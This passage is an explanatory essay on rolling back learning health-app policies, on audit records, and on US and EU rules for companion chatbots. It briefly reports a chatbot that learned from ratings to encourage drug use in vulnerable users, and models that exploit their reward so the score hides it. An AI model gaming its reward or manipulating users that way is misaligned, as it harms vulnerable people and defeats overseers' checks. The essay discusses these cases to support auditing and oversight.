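Rolling back means returning to an earlier version of the policy. If a program learns every week and staff need five weeks to detect a harm, several recent versions may share it, so restoring last week's version may not be enough. The developer has to keep every version, with the evidence of how it performed, and decide beforehand which one counts as safe. If no earlier version does, the app should fall back on a simple fixed rule, such as sending nothing on days when the user is distressed.

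Learning must stop at the same time, or the program may return to the harmful policy within a few updates. If the recent data were corrupted, the developer can exclude them and retrain. But if they were accurate and the program correctly learned that unhappy people reply more, it would learn the same thing again from new data, so the developer would have to change the reward or the constraint before restarting the program.

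When a developer rolls back the policy, the records of what each user has received should stay current, because restoring the whole database from a backup can let the system send unsafe prompts. Suppose a user has had three prompts on distressed days this month but had received none when the developer made the backup. After a full restore, the filter would allow three more. A full restore could also erase the record that a user is waiting for a clinician after a crisis, which would let ordinary prompts resume.

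Clinical trials usually don't allow unplanned changes to the algorithm, so the protocol should state the conditions for a rollback and the version to restore. Staff should also rehearse the rollback with test accounts before release, including on phones that are offline when the alarm goes off, because those phones may keep following the old schedule until they reconnect.

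## What outside auditors need and what the law requires

Suppose the developer of the invented app reports that users received an average of 2.9 prompts on distressed days last month, within the limit of 3. That figure may be right, but the detector may have missed many distressed days, or the developer may have changed the definition of distress mid-month. To check, an outside auditor needs records that only the company can keep, and few laws so far require it to keep them.

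### The audit file

| What the file contains | False claim it would expose |
|---|---|
| Every version of the written constraints, with dates and approvals | "The app stayed within its limit", when the developer raised the limit from 3 to 6 after a breach |
| The definition of each cost, and evidence of the detector's accuracy in each group | "Users averaged 3 units", when missed days bring the true figure to 3.7 |
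| Training settings, including every part of the reward and its weight | "We don't reward time in the app", when the reward includes a small term for session length |
| Safety-test data and code, with a record of every attempt | "The policy passed at 95% confidence", when nine earlier candidates had failed on the same users |
| The probability of each action, stored at the time | "Old records show the new policy is safe", when they are worth only 12 users' data |
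| Logs of blocked proposals, deliveries and incidents | "The policy has learned to be careful", when the filter blocks half its prompts |
| Access to the released version for fresh tests | "Harmful replies are rare", when the developer's test prompts left out the users most at risk |

Zhao asks for part of this file in a proposed "evidence card", which would list every component of the reward with its scale and timing, all the constraints, and the people who helped choose them. For a chatbot, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the grader's instructions, thresholds and scoring rules as part of the reward and recommends keeping a record of each version. A developer could change what a chatbot learns by editing one sentence of the grader's instructions, even with every weight unchanged.

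The file also needs the full record of what the system did. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the reward goes up when a model learns to exploit it, so the score cannot show that this has happened.

An auditor has to be able to trust the dates and the logs. Before release, the developer can deposit a digital fingerprint of the constraints with an outside body. Any later edit to the constraints would produce a different fingerprint. To check the logs, the auditor can enrol test phones and compare what they receive with what the log shows. The developer must not know which phones belong to the auditor. If the log omitted 5% of deliveries at random, 60 test deliveries would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one omission.

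### Reward Reports, an earlier proposal

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a public document that developers would update throughout a system's life. It argues that existing formats, such as model cards, describe a model at one moment, while a learning system changes with use and can change the people around it.

A Reward Report has six parts: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. Developers list what the reward includes and which "oversight metrics" they monitor but leave out of the reward, and explain why. An oversight metric resembles a cost in a constrained problem, though it need not have a limit. Developers also state in advance what would make them revise the report, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold, and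 record each update and its reason in a changelog. Developers mostly provide descriptions, so a reader could learn that a developer had raised a limit but could not recalculate whether the app had met it.

The researchers wrote example Reward Reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022), they invited others to a workshop that June to write more. In their policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), they hoped that the reports would eventually support certification in each field and that regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission would read them.

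The idea has had more uptake in research than in practice. A journal published the policy paper in 2023, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) and *Silent Updates* (2026) both cite the work. The project's web page, Reward Reports, offers a template but names no company that uses it. Newer proposals are similar and also voluntary. They include Zhao's card and a "policy card" in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that would state where a policy is valid and how it should fail safely.

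### State laws on companion chatbots

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, detect when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and refer those users to help. Ten add protections for minors, and several forbid chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Independent audits are not among the common requirements.

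Of the twelve laws, California's is SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). California and New York both went further in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September, and CalMatters (2026) publishes its text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), on 28 October.

| | SB 243 (California) | SB 1119 (California) | S9051B (New York) |
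|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted behaviour | Suicide and self-harm content; sexual content for known minors | 14 behaviours towards under-18s, including flattery, romance and encouraging emotional reliance | 12 features for under-18s, including simulated emotions, flattery and use of old personal disclosures |
| Assessment or audit | None | Risk assessment before each new or substantially modified chatbot; audits every two years | None |
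| By whom | – | Operator assesses; outside auditor audits | – |
| When | In force; yearly reports from July 2027 | Main duties from July 2027; first audits by January 2029 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Published | Crisis protocol; yearly number of crisis referrals | Child safety policy; high-level summary of each audit | Nothing |

None of these laws applies to a toothbrushing app or an insulin adviser that has no chatbot. California's laws cover chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. New York's new law is broader and covers most generative systems that hold a continuing conversation.

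The number of referrals that SB 243 makes public is hard to interpret. If 1,000 users express suicidal thoughts, an operator that detects 90% of them reports 900 referrals and one that detects 60% reports 600, so the less safe product looks safer. In July 2025, the draft bill required independent audits, a public summary of them, and a count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law has none of these requirements, but it does require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, a phrase that Tobey and colleagues attribute only to Hawaii.

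SB 1119 restores audits, at least for large companies. It also turns off push notifications and long-term memory for children by default, and limits children's use to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Before release, the operator must evaluate each kind of harm the law covers, explain its methods, and record what it did to reduce the risks. An auditor must later report whether the operator "established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law.

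The audit required by law mainly covers procedures. The auditor receives the documents reasonably necessary for the audit and must describe how the operator tested its safeguards. The law doesn't set an acceptable rate of harm, and it has no specific provisions on reward weights, action probabilities or the auditor's right to run new tests. The public sees only a high-level summary, while the state's attorney general receives a fuller one and can demand the report itself for cause.

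A companion law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from auditing their own work and requires them to report any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. But those rules bind only registered auditors, and the state has until January 2029 to open the register. SB 1119 has its own detailed independence rules, but only in a version that lapses if AB 1405 takes effect on time. The first audits are also due by January 2029, so some could happen before the detailed rules apply, although SB 1119 still requires an independent third party.

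New York's law prohibits certain results rather than requiring a process. A violation can cost up to $25,000, and a court can order the operator to destroy an algorithm trained on unlawfully obtained data. The law covers a feature that appears "at any point" in an interaction, so a low average rate may not be enough. The restrictions also apply to adults until the operator determines that they are not minors.

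### Medical devices and the European Union

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat a condition, but generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone. It is therefore likely to review an insulin adviser, but not a walking app that makes no medical claims. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety normally requires a new submission, which is impractical for a program that learns every week.

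In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA authority to approve *predetermined change control plans*. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking approval again. A plan for an insulin adviser might allow monthly retraining if every new version passed a stated test for low blood sugar on fresh data. Raising the limit in that test would fall outside the plan. Of the rules described here, these plans come closest to a written constraint with a safety test, and a regulator reviews them before the changes are made.

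The FDA has been more hesitant about generative chatbots for mental health. When its advisers discussed them in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any. SB 1119 lets a chatbot diagnose or treat a child only if it is an FDA-regulated medical device and meets federal health-privacy rules, so no generative chatbot would have qualified then.

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, a chatbot that learned from ratings to encourage drug use in a few gullible users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, might be illegal even if nobody intended that result.

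Since the same date, the Act has also banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, a system that detects distress from a person's voice is legal, but since August 2026 whoever uses it has had to tell the people concerned. A detector that reads only text falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition because it uses no biometric data. The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, and so requires testing, logging and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

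### Two duties as constraints

Some legal duties are already constraints, but most are harder to translate into constraints. To enforce California's two-hour daily limit on children's chatting, a system only needs to track time and reliably recognise children.

Both California laws expect an operator to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A measurable version would be

P(no referral | the user expresses suicidal thoughts) ≤ 1/1,000.

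By the rule of three, supporting this claim takes about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. In the study of the chatbot Ash, clinicians found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 1% of randomly chosen conversations. At that rate, they would have to read about 300,000 conversations to collect enough real cases. An operator would probably settle for invented test messages, which are unlikely to include a private code like the one that Ash's classifier missed.

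Translating the laws into a formula also changes the duty. The laws require a protocol, so an operator with a sound protocol may comply even when one referral fails. The formula instead limits failures to one in every thousand, whether or not the operator has a protocol. Under either version, compliance does not depend on whether the referral helped.

SB 1119 also requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. An auditor could fail a chatbot if a clinician finds such encouragement in more than 1% of simulated conversations. This test would miss the warm nightly replies described earlier. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) likewise argues that the law's real target is a pattern across many messages.

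The alternative is to measure dependence, using the limit from the larger invented app. After 90 days, the percentage of users whose dependence score has risen substantially may be at most 2 points higher than in a comparison group. If 5% of children would get worse anyway and the chatbot had no effect, a trial would need about 1,500 children in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the chatbot met the limit. The trial would measure the harm that matters, but a chatbot that encouraged children to rely on it without making them more dependent would pass, even though its operator might have broken the law.

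Both versions drop the word "reasonable", which lets a court consider what the operator knew, what else it could have done and how vulnerable the child was. A 1% threshold doesn't distinguish an operator that ignored an easy remedy from one that tried every remedy available.

### Arguments over mandatory audits

The best argument for making audits compulsory is that much of the evidence exists only if the company records it at the time. If a family sues two years later, nobody can reconstruct an action's probability if the app never stored it. Companies also choose the definitions behind their own safety scores, and the history of Reward Reports suggests that few will publish full documentation voluntarily. The developers with most to hide are the least likely to ask for an assessment, which is a weakness of voluntary schemes such as the one in another California law, SB 813. According to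 the California State Senate, SB 813 sets up independent organisations from January 2027 to assess AI systems whose developers request it.

Cost is the most common objection. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called an early draft a step in the right direction but opposed it unless amended. A startup group told the California State Assembly that a parallel bill would burden small companies disproportionately, while a children's advocacy institute said the bill did not go far enough. A hypothetical $200,000 audit would take 20% of the revenue of a company earning $1 million and 0.04% for one earning $500 million. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from audits until 2032. This meets the objection, but it also exempts small companion apps, which may have the fewest safety staff. Requiring small companies to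 keep the file and auditing a random few each year would cost less than auditing them all.

Audits can also invade the privacy they are supposed to protect, since someone may have to read children's conversations. SB 1119 lets operators limit what auditors copy, note down or remove, but AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the evidence behind their findings for at least ten years. An auditor who cannot take copies will struggle to keep that evidence, and without it nobody could re-examine the audit. One solution would be to seal the evidence on the operator's premises and give the auditor a digital fingerprint of it to detect any changes.

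Vague terms are a problem for both operators and auditors. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. If the law does not define flattery, the operator has to, and the auditor may then be able to confirm only that the operator met its own definition. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing example conversations and stating whether the chatbot's replies are allowed. Some cases would remain open, because clinicians disagree about many such replies.

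The company being audited also chooses and pays the auditor, and AB 1405 expressly allows reasonable payment. An auditor who reports too many problems may not be hired again, which gives auditors an incentive to report fewer. The law bars auditors from assigning anyone to audit a company where that person held a relevant job in the previous 12 months, but this does not remove the incentive. A regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, but California has not adopted this approach.

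I would give most weight to the objection that children would lose support under New York's law. Since the law doesn't provide for an audit, an operator's safest course is to make its chatbot cold. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum. Telling a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" might count as flattery. And if a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts, the chatbot may be unable to use the earlier message to warn them.

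The same rule could forbid a safety constraint. Suppose the larger invented app let its chatbot talk to teenagers. To limit prompts on distressed days, it has to ask how they feel and remember the answers for 30 days. New York restricts both unprompted questions about a minor's emotions and the use of anything a minor said about their mental health more than 12 hours earlier. The app might therefore have to stop counting the days on which it should limit prompts. California avoids this conflict by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory.
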